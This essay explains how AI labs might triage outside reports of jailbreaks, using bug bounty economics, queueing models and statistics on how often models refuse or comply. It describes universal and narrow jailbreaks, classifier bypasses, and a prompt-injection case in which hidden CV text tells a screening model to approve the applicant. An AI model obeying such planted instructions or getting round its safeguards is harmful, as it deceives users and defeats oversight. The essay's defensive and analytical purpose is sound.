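# How AI labs should triage outside reports of jailbreaks and other unsafe model behavior

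## What a jailbreak report is and what triage has to decide

AI labs train their models to decline certain requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. People outside the labs regularly find ways past both, and some of them report what they find to the labs. Triage means deciding, for each report, who handles it, whether it is true, how urgent it is and what to tell the reporter. The software industry has long sorted reports of security flaws, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted them since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Labs have had much less practice, and procedures developed for code are hard to apply to reports about what a model says or does.

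### One report, four decisions

Suppose a stranger sends a lab this message: "Your chatbot writes scam emails. I got it to write one that pretends to be from a bank. I've attached the prompt and a screenshot. It worked twice. This is critical."

The lab first has to decide which team should handle the report. A report that someone can read other customers' chats belongs with the engineers who secure servers and accounts. A report that the model wrote a fake bank email belongs with the people who train the model or run its filters. Outsiders can hardly know how a lab divides this work, and labs sometimes move reports between teams. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its older security bounty, it warned that its teams might reroute submissions between the two. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts,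 and found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report and that many researchers did not know which channels existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report jailbreaks themselves, have had to go through personal contacts to get a finding to the right team. The law also affects routing, because merely possessing or submitting sexual abuse material involving children may be a crime, even when it is evidence for a report. In those cases, the lab needs to direct the reporter to the proper authorities before anyone attaches a file.

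Verifying a report is harder than it looks. Someone who writes that "it worked twice" has left out how often it failed. If an employee pastes the prompt into the current model and gets a refusal, the claim may still be true, because the stranger may have used another version, or the screenshot may show only the end of a long conversation. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access route (a website, a programming interface, another company's product) and the user's location, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. The lab wants to know the reproduction rate, the share of attempts under stated conditions in which the behavior occurs, which it can estimate only by running the prompt repeatedly. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, must also look at the email itself,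 which may be a usable fraud or a weak template.

If the claim holds up, the lab has to set its priority by asking whether anyone could have written the same email unaided, whether the technique also works for worse requests, and whether the reporter has already posted it online. Organizations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that the last question is critical for triage, yet only the CERT and Google forms asked it. The lab also has to consider priority before it finishes verifying a claim, because verification takes staff time. A one-line claim about a chemical weapon deserves earlier and more frequent attempts to reproduce it than a well-documented report about a bank email.

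Triage also has to decide how to reply. At a minimum, the reporter wants to know that someone read the message. They also want a verdict, reasons, perhaps money, and an answer about publication. Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter delays publishing for an agreed time so that the developer can fix the problem, which requires the developer to answer. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre says people tend to email a flaw to the developer and never hear back, or shame the company on social media.

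A lab can close a report that describes a real and important problem (a false rejection) or treat a report as real or serious when it is not (a false acceptance). A false acceptance wastes engineers' time and delays the reports waiting behind it.

### How a software bug bounty does the job

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability disclosure program publishes a channel and rules for reporting them but does not pay. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide the bounty process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, reviewers validate it, the company fixes the problem, and the company pays according to its policy.

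Many companies run their programs through HackerOne, a platform that tracks each report through a set of states, starting with awaiting validation. If a company has bought HackerOne's triage service, the platform's staff check the report and the company then reviews their work. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's internal runbook, tells engineers to "trust but verify" that outside check. Engineers should work by severity, take the oldest reports first, and question the reporter where necessary. They should then close duplicates, decide whether each remaining report is out of scope or describes an intended feature, and score the severity of the rest.

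On HackerOne, "triaged" means only that someone has validated the report and passed it on for repair. A report that lacks detail is marked "needs more info", and if it stays that way for more than 30 days, it closes without harm to the reporter. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the closing labels, which also affect a reporter's public reputation score.

| Closing label | Meaning | Effect on reputation |
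|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company has fixed the problem, and nobody can reproduce it any longer | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | None |
| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the issue, or the company already knew of it | From +2 to −5, depending on the original report |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no security implications | −5 |
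| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

Triage would probably classify the bank email as "informative," which is a broad label. HackerOne applies it to out-of-scope reports, known issues and risks that the company has accepted. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejecting one class of software report, they needed twelve categories for "informative" alone, including problems that nobody could reproduce, faults in another company's product, low-impact findings and intended behavior. Any figure for the share of invalid reports therefore depends on whether its definition of "invalid" includes informative reports.

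These labels also depend heavily on whether the issue can be reproduced, which the scheme treats as a yes-or-no question. HackerOne describes a triaged vulnerability as live and reproducible, a resolved one as no longer reproducible, and a "not applicable" report as lacking a reproducible issue.

### Jailbreaks, classifiers and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and unblocks behavior the developer meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a universal jailbreak, in the form of one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions. We can't tell from the stranger's report which kind the bank email is, because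 both successes were with the same request. Somebody would have to try the technique on other requests to find out.

Many labs add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifiers only for requests within that margin. A reporter can therefore be right that the safeguard failed without having obtained anything dangerous, which can easily lead to disputes over severity.

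Prompt injection is a related problem with a different victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no contact with the system and only alters something it reads. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, but its terms overlap because it also describes attackers injecting jailbreaks. When routing a report, it helps to ask who is harmed. In the bank-email case the user misuses the model, whereas in the recruiter's case someone else deceives the user.

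Both problems are behavioral vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in what a model says or does rather than defects in the code or servers around it. Longpre and colleagues use a broader term, "flaw", for any conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They reserve "incident" for events that have already caused harm, loss or policy violations. The bank email is a flaw. If somebody had used it to empty an account, the lab would also have an incident, which would be more urgent.

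### What differs from a software report

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) contrasts traditional software, which follows instructions that people wrote, with AI systems, which run on probabilistic rules learned from data. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this makes a model's weaknesses harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. An engineer who reproduces a software bug can usually trace it to a faulty line of code, but CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* points out that a model's inner workings are often opaque even to its developers. Some software bugs are intermittent too, but variation is normal for models, so one failed attempt to reproduce a reported behavior is weak evidence against the report.

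Judging whether a model's output is harmful often depends on how it will be used. A fake bank email might serve a thief or a fraud-awareness class, whereas a bug that exposes customers' mail is a flaw whatever the finder intended. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic makes the same point about hacking tasks, where the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A grader can't tell either from a screenshot. Software reviewers can rate severity with a standard method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity. Rating software severity still takes some negotiation. *Narratives Mislead* tests AI models on 240 software reports whose CVSS ratings the vendor and researcher agreed on during triage.

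The "chatbot" in an outside report is a combination of a model, developer's instructions that the user may never see, classifiers, access controls, and monitoring after the fact. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback, so a lab that tests a report on Thursday may be testing a different product from the one the reporter used on Monday, even though the name is the same. The reporter can't check for this, but a lab can if it keeps dated records of the whole configuration.

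Duplicate reports are hard to identify because one technique can produce endless prompts. David C observes that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack so that it avoids a filter for known bad phrases. Two reports may describe the same weakness in almost entirely different words, and reports that look similar may exploit different components. HackerOne lets companies mark reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all. That rule is sensible if everyone knows what counts as a fix, but CERT/CC notes that with AI systems it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

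A repair can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported jailbreak, it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Even that block rate falls short of "resolved" in HackerOne's sense. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection, an old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by writing the query so that the database never treats the input as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a proper fix, because a model draws no inherent line between instructions and data, though labs can lower the odds of an attack. Google has said that such repairs require long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

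### What stays the same, and what can count as evidence

Piao and colleagues set out an opposing view, that AI vulnerabilities are nothing special because the result of a failure matters more than its mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This seems right for leaks and hijacked accounts, and a lab can handle those reports much as it handles any other security bug. It helps less with the bank email, where the result itself is in dispute.

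The human side of triage changes little. Strangers with mixed motives send more claims than staff can check without rushing, several people report the same thing, and a confident tone is not evidence. In both fields, good presentation has also become a less useful sign of quality. According to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), well-written reports often used to reflect careful analysis, but inexperienced or hostile senders can now generate text in the expected form, so the bottleneck is checking whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's cyber security and AI security agencies ask AI developers for practices familiar from bug bounty programs, including a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce.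 The agencies also warn that triage may bring significant overheads.

Labs publish little about how they triage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that labs grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers make the reports public or share them with competitors. Much of the argument about what labs should do therefore relies on analogy with software. Lessons from software apply most reliably when they concern people (what attracts weak reports, how a queue behaves, how reporters interpret silence) and least reliably when they assume that a reviewer can run a test once and know the answer.

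The available kinds of evidence can establish different things. Economic theory can predict the direction of an incentive's effect but not its size, and statistics can show how much a given number of attempts proves. Bounty platforms' records provide real frequencies, but only for software. Experiments with human and AI reviewers measure mistakes by comparing their verdicts with past ones, which may themselves be wrong. Published policies show what a company promises, which may differ from what it does. Direct evidence about language models is scarcer. It consists of a live exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that produced 200 reports on one model, and a single case from 2026, the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic and the US government reacted very differently to the same report. Interviews with people who submit reports, considered alongside standards and law, mostly help establish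 how long a lab can reasonably take to answer.

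## Economic theory: why weak reports arrive and what mistakes cost

Someone who finds a possible flaw can check it before reporting it, or send it in and leave the checking to the company. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this choice mathematically to explain why bounty programs receive so many invalid reports. In the paper, a report is invalid if it is spam, describes a flaw that does not exist or has no security impact, or falls outside the program's scope.

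### Why hunters skip validation

In the model, a group of hunters looks for flaws in an organization's product. A hunter spends time t searching and makes D(t) discoveries. Each extra hour adds fewer discoveries than the one before. A fixed share of the discoveries, Φ, is valid. The hunter can then spend time v on validation and learn whether each of I(v) discoveries is valid. Hunters check the easiest ones first, so validation has diminishing returns too. They drop the discoveries they have shown to be invalid and report the rest, including those they never checked.

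The organization pays an average bounty b for each valid report. An hour of the hunter's time is worth W, which is what the hunter could have gained by doing something else. The hunter's utility is:

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

The first part is income and the second is the cost of time. Validation time, v, appears only in the second. A hunter who checks nothing still reports every valid discovery and collects every bounty. An hour of checking therefore costs W and earns nothing, so the best choice of v is zero. A higher bounty doesn't change this. It makes longer searches worthwhile, which increases valid and invalid reports in the same proportion.

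The organization gains V from each valid report, pays b for it, and spends C on processing any report, valid or not. Its utility is:

(V − b) × Φ × D(t) − C × (valid reports + invalid reports)

The number of invalid reports is (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v)). The hunter has no reason to prevent invalid reports because only the organization pays for them.

As an illustration, suppose hunters make 100 discoveries, of which 30 are valid. Without validation, the organization receives 100 reports. If each takes $100 of staff time to process, the organization spends $7,000 on the 70 invalid ones.

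AI tools probably make this worse, because they reduce the cost of producing reports that look like findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the cost of generating candidate reports from the cost of validating them, and divides the total by the number that turn out to be genuine. Suppose that generating a candidate is free and validating one takes an hour at $100. Each genuine finding then costs about $333 if 30% of candidates are genuine, and about $3,333 if only 3% are. The same tools can also make validation cheaper, for example by writing a test that reproduces the flaw, but hunters still need a reason to run the test.

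The model assumes that hunters respond to money, and the evidence is mixed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its bounties in July 2024, by up to 200% for the highest-impact flaws. Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated, from more than 3,800 monthly program records on HackerOne, that the supply of reports typically responded little to bounty size. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns a large raise at one famous company and the other a median across many programs. Labs also receive jailbreak reports through channels that pay nothing, which the model can't explain because its hunters don't take part when the bounty is zero. But an unpaid reporter who loses nothing by being wrong has no more financial reason to check the report than a paid one.

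The model's assumption that validation always gives the right answer fits jailbreaks less well. Someone who reports a prompt that produces a fake bank email can easily run it twenty more times, and a lab can reasonably ask for that. But they can't test it against a private grading rubric or classifiers that the lab changes later, so some invalid reports will come from people who checked carefully.

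### Three remedies and what they lose

Laszka and colleagues compare three ways to get hunters to validate their reports before submitting them. Under an accuracy threshold, the organization accepts reports only from hunters whose share of valid reports stays above a set level. A report-rate limit caps how many reports each hunter can send in a given period. A validation reward gives hunters a financial incentive to be accurate. It can be a bonus for accurate hunters, but the version Laszka and colleagues analyze deducts money from a hunter's bounties for each invalid report.

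In the illustrative case, a 50% accuracy threshold means that hunters can send at most one invalid report for each valid one. They have 30 valid discoveries and 70 invalid ones, so they must drop 40 of the invalid ones. They don't know in advance which discoveries are invalid. Because 70% of them are, hunters have to validate about 57 to find 40 they can drop. The organization then receives 60 reports, half of them valid. This calculation assumes that hunters search as much as they would without the threshold. In the full model, the threshold means more work for each discovery, so hunters may search less or give up, and some valid reports disappear along with the invalid ones.

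If 70% of discoveries are invalid and each invalid report brings a $20 deduction, checking a discovery before reporting it saves the hunter $14 on average. The hunter will check every discovery that takes less than $14 worth of time to check and send in the rest unchecked.

Laszka and colleagues estimated the benefits for a hypothetical organization in which 20% of discoveries are valid and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing one. They first assumed that all hunters validate equally well, then added a second group who are worse at it.

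| Remedy | Best gain in the organization's utility, one type of hunter | Best gain, two types of hunter | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% | Turns away or overburdens hunters who find real flaws but validate poorly |
| Report-rate limit | 55% | 13% | Suppresses productive hunters if set too low, and does little if set too high |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% | Deters hunters if the bounty is small |

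The sizes of these gains depend on the chosen numbers, though Laszka and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with other reasonable values. The more useful finding is that a badly chosen rate limit can leave the organization worse off than no limit, while the other two remedies work over a wide range of settings. The validation reward does best when hunters differ from one another, because each can decide how much checking is worth their time.

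An accuracy threshold works poorly for people with no record, such as a biologist who stumbles on one dangerous answer. Deductions would also punish honest reporters for disagreeing with a grader whose rules they can't see. Cantina, a bounty platform, uses a milder version. It takes a deposit with each submission, keeps the money if the report is spam or low-effort AI text, and refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith. That seems a better fit for jailbreaks, though even a refundable deposit will put off some people who weren't expecting to be paid for their reports.

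*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), which describes Cantina's rule, examines what a company loses when such barriers drive hunters away. In its model, skilled hunters and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Deposits, caps and demands for a working demonstration burden only the hunters, because attackers never use the reporting channel. With fewer hunters, attackers find the flaws first more often. In the main numerical example, tougher rules reduce the number of skilled hunters from about 26 to 9, which raises total costs by 9% for a company with no triage costs. If triage is expensive enough, the savings on processing outweigh the extra damage. Companies with the most to lose from a breach need the largest triage savings to break even.

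The model's numbers are again invented, and it leaves out low-quality reports, which the rules are supposed to deter. It is good evidence that barriers have a hidden downside, but a lab can't use it to judge whether the benefits outweigh that downside. The race also fits jailbreaks imperfectly. In the model, a company notices and repairs a flaw once an attacker exploits it, whereas people may misuse a jailbreak for months without the lab noticing, which would make losing a report more harmful.

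Oyama and colleagues offer a test that labs could apply to their own records. A new rule has certainly helped if it saved more money than the damage from one exploited flaw times the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and the lab receives two fewer valid severe reports. If an exploited flaw costs $20,000, the possible damage is $40,000 and the rule helped. If it costs $1 million, the possible damage is $2 million and the test can't show whether the rule helped. Labs should be wary of judging the rule by how well the remaining hunters do, because each faces less competition and succeeds more often even as total coverage falls.

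### When to investigate and when to close

In Laszka and colleagues' model, the organization never wrongly rejects a report. It pays the processing cost, learns whether the report is valid, and collects the full value if it is. The model's main gap for labs is that it omits wrongful rejections, which can leave a dangerous behavior in place and discourage the reporter. Oyama and colleagues treat the chance of wrongful rejection as another deterrent to taking part, so fewer people report later.

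A simple rule brings this cost in. Let p be the probability that the report is real, L the loss that the lab avoids by confirming and acting on it, and c the cost of checking. The lab should investigate when:

p × L > c

The figures in these two cases are illustrative. For the bank email, suppose the avoidable loss is $500 and a check costs $100. The lab should investigate if the claim is more than 20% likely to be real. At 10%, the check is worth only $50, so the lab should close the report. For a one-line claim that the model gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon, suppose the avoidable loss is $10 million and a check costs $2,000 because it needs a specialist. The lab should investigate if the probability is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. At 1%, the check is worth $100,000, fifty times its cost.

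Anyone can type "chemical weapon", and if labs accepted reporters' own estimates of the damage, reporters would soon exaggerate it. The lab has to make its own estimate of L, and lower p as unsupported claims of the same kind turn out to be false. If only one such message in 10,000 is real, the expected loss is $1,000, which justifies a $20 first look but no longer a $2,000 check. L must also include only the loss the lab can prevent. If the instructions are widely available in libraries, or the lab has no way to stop the behavior, L is much smaller than the harm described. If a check would catch a real problem only 60% of the time, the lab should multiply p × L by 0.6.

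False acceptance also has costs, and staff time may be the smallest. A lab that believes a report may tighten a classifier, which then blocks legitimate users. Suppose a lab handles 10 million harmless requests a day, the change wrongly blocks one in 1,000, and each wrong block costs the user 50 cents in lost time. Users then lose $5,000 a day, or $150,000 over a month. These numbers are illustrative too, but even a tiny error rate adds up when it applies to everyone.

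Security teams face a similar choice when a monitoring system flags a possible attack. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets the threshold for escalating an alert at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed attack. For the chemical weapon claim, if $10 million is now the loss avoided minus the cost of the fix, the threshold is $150,000 / $10,150,000, or about 1.5%. If the lab had to choose immediately between tightening the classifier and doing nothing, it should tighten it whenever the claim was more than 1.5% likely to be true.

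Usually the lab can also check first. Doctors have the same three options: do nothing, test, or treat. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that separate them. Below the test threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test, and above the treatment threshold, the doctor is confident enough to treat without one. The right thresholds depend on how much harm the disease and the treatment can do. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy, because it does serious harm.

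For the weapon claim, a reliable and immediate $2,000 check is better than closing the report if the claim has more than a 0.02% chance of being true. The check is also better than blocking straight away unless that chance is above about 98.7%, because it costs less than the expected damage from blocking users unnecessarily. If the check takes a week, during which people may use the technique, the case for a temporary block is much stronger. The lab can remove the block if the claim turns out to be false.

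The fix for the bank email, by contrast, isn't worth making even if the report is certainly true, because it would cost users $150,000 to prevent $500 of fraud. A lab therefore needs to record whether a report is true separately from whether it justifies a change. If the lab tells the reporter only that the report is closed, the reporter may reasonably think the lab didn't believe it.

### How volume becomes delay

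So far, the cost of checking a report has been staff time. When reports are waiting in line, each check also delays the ones behind it. The simplest queue model assumes that reports arrive at random, that checking times vary around an average, and that one team works through them one at a time. The mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is then:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a team can check 10 reports a day. If an average of 8 arrive each day, a report takes half a day on average, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, so a 19% rise in volume quadruples the delay. At 9.9 a day, the average is ten days. The team has spare capacity in all three cases, but random bursts create a backlog, and a team that is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear it.

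In *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture, Odoni (2006) shows the same effect with an airport runway that can handle 48 planes an hour. A 1% increase in traffic lengthens the average wait by about 3% when 30 planes arrive per hour, and by about 19% when 45 arrive. Managers who look only at how many reports their team closes each day may not foresee long delays.

If arrivals reach capacity, the formula no longer applies because the line keeps growing. This can happen suddenly. Oyama and colleagues report that Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, cited a 334% increase in its queue volume over three weeks. If a team that can handle 10 reports a day went from receiving 8 a day to 35, its backlog would grow by 25 every day.

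Because of this, invalid reports do more harm than the processing cost in Laszka and colleagues' model captures. The accuracy threshold in the earlier example cut reports by 40%, from 100 to 60. The same cut here would reduce the team's incoming reports from 9.5 a day to 5.7, and the average time from two days to less than a quarter of a day. The team would get to valid reports sooner, provided the threshold had not kept people from submitting them.

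### Priority queues and quick first checks

Suppose that of the 9.5 reports a day, 0.5 are urgent and 9 are ordinary. If the lab checks reports in the order they arrive, both kinds take two days. If it moves urgent reports to the front of the line, without interrupting a check already under way, urgent reports take about 0.2 days and ordinary ones about 2.1, according to the formulas in TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system with priorities*. Urgent reports move ten times faster, and ordinary ones take only about 5% longer because urgent reports are rare. Most of the benefit would disappear if reporters could mark their own reports as urgent.

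A less serious report should sometimes go first because it is quicker to check. Odoni shows that if the cost of delay rises steadily with time, the best order ranks reports by the cost of a day's delay divided by the hours they take to check. A report that costs $1,000 per day of delay and takes ten hours to check scores 100. One that costs $200 per day and takes half an hour scores 400, so it should go first. A claim about a chemical weapon would normally outrank both, however long it took to check.

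Under strict priority, if urgent work uses up all the team's capacity, ordinary reports wait indefinitely and their reporters never hear back. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) compares strict priority with a system in which a patient's priority grows with time spent waiting. If urgent reports gained ten points a day and ordinary ones gained one, an ordinary report that had waited eleven days would go ahead of an urgent report that had waited one. This keeps old reports moving, but a lab would probably want to exempt claims of catastrophic harm from this system.

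All of this assumes that the lab knows which reports are urgent, but in practice it has only a rough signal, such as the report's wording or an automated score. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) shows that serving customers in exact order of an imperfect score works better than any fixed number of priority classes if the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate. In simulations where the harm accelerated, that method did poorly and two broad classes did well. The harm from a jailbreak may well accelerate as people share it, so a lab may lose little by simply sorting reports into urgent and ordinary.

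A quick first look can improve the signal, but it takes time from the same staff. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022), in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, worked out when it is worthwhile for a single worker who can serve each customer immediately or first spend time classifying them, with some risk of error. Suppose that 5% of reports are urgent, that delaying an urgent one does 100 times as much harm as delaying any other, that the first look classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and that a full check takes an hour. By their formula, the first look can be worthwhile only if it takes less than about 38 minutes. If urgent reports were only slightly more important than the rest, the limit would be far lower.

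Sun and colleagues compared classifying every customer with classifying none, and found that classifying everyone is better only at moderate load. When few customers are waiting, the order of service hardly matters. When the worker is nearly overwhelmed, classification adds work and makes everybody wait longer. The result for heavy load depends on every customer eventually getting full service, which isn't true of reports. A lab can close a report after the first look and save the time of a full check.

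That saving can be large. A team that checks 10 reports in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. Suppose a five-minute first look lets it close 60% of them. The average report then takes about 24 minutes, and capacity roughly doubles to 20 a day. With 9.5 reports arriving a day, the average time falls from two days to about a tenth of a day.

A lab that closes reports after five minutes will wrongly reject more of them. Suppose 3% of the reports closed this way describe real problems. If each of those problems is like the bank email, with $500 at stake, the lab loses $1,500 for every 100 reports it closes and saves 80 hours of checking, which is probably a good trade. But missing one real weapon claim with $10 million at stake would wipe out the savings from hundreds of thousands of closed reports. The lab can therefore settle minor claims with a five-minute look, but for grave ones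 it should usually use that look only to decide how soon a specialist reads them.

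## How many attempts it takes to confirm or dismiss a claim

So far, we have treated a check as a single test that takes some effort and gives a fairly reliable answer. Checking a jailbreak report takes a series of attempts, and the lab has to choose how many to make. If an employee runs the bank-email prompt ten times and the model refuses every time, whether the lab should close the report depends on how often the behavior occurs, how much harm it could do, and how well the lab recognizes it.

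### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail later

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Each token affects the ones after it, so a reply that opens with "Sure" may continue very differently from one that opens with "Sorry."

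A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to changes in batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. A user's answer therefore depends partly on how busy the server is. The company asked a Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." After the company replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the server ran more slowly.

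Commercial models vary too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. The wording can change while the decision to answer or refuse stays the same. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12% to 58% of answers were identical when the same test ran again at temperature 0, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely affects tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, so rounding probably matters most for borderline requests.

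Other differences come from the product around the model. The stranger may have reached the bank email after twenty earlier messages, after a web search returned a particular page, or on an account with saved preferences. The lab may have changed a classifier since then. AI companies also update or retire models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left commercial models out of its study of AI graders partly for this reason. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes.

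Repeating the prompt averages out variation from random sampling and rounding, but it doesn't correct for missing conversation history or a changed classifier. A lab that tests under the wrong conditions can therefore fail to reproduce the behavior a thousand times and learn very little about the report.

### How far refusals vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's random draws). An AI grader labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 answers, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. It changed for 5% to 12% when the temperature was held at 0,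 and for 13% to 24% when it was held at 1.

Some of those changes were small. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a change fell from 25% to 11%. The variation also depended heavily on the subject. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label, which was true of 89% of requests about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm.

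Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because for one model the majority label from three answers matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. That advice suits benchmark scoring, but the majority is the wrong standard for triage. If a model refuses 17 times and complies three times, a report that it complied is correct even though the majority label is "refusal."

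Repeating a request thousands of times reveals much rarer failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, again without jailbreaks. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An AI graded the answers, and even an excellent grader will make some mistakes in 10,000 tries, so the true figures may be lower.

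Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the result more than repeating the same prompt. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An employee who retypes a prompt from a screenshot, or tidies it up, may therefore be testing a different claim.

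There is less public evidence on large commercial models, partly because researchers who send them harmful requests risk breaking the provider's terms or losing their accounts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o then complied fully about 3.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 3.6%. All the variation came from a minority of the original prompts, and neither model ever complied with a request for working malware. These two models are no longer current, and the others studied are much smaller than those the leading labs sell. The measurements are good evidence that reproduction rates are often low but above zero, though a lab has to measure the rate in its own product.

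### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same binomial model to estimate how often a language model fails on a given prompt, and shows that a few attempts prove little when that rate is low.

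| True reproduction rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If the bank-email prompt works 5% of the time, an employee who tries it ten times will probably see only refusals, while an outsider who tries it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. People report their successes, so the lab will often hear from the person who tried 100 times, or from someone whose single attempt worked when 100 people each tried once.

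The lab should ask how many attempts the reporter made. If "it worked twice" means twice in two attempts, the success rate is probably above 22%. If it means twice in 40, the rate is probably between 0.6% and 17%.

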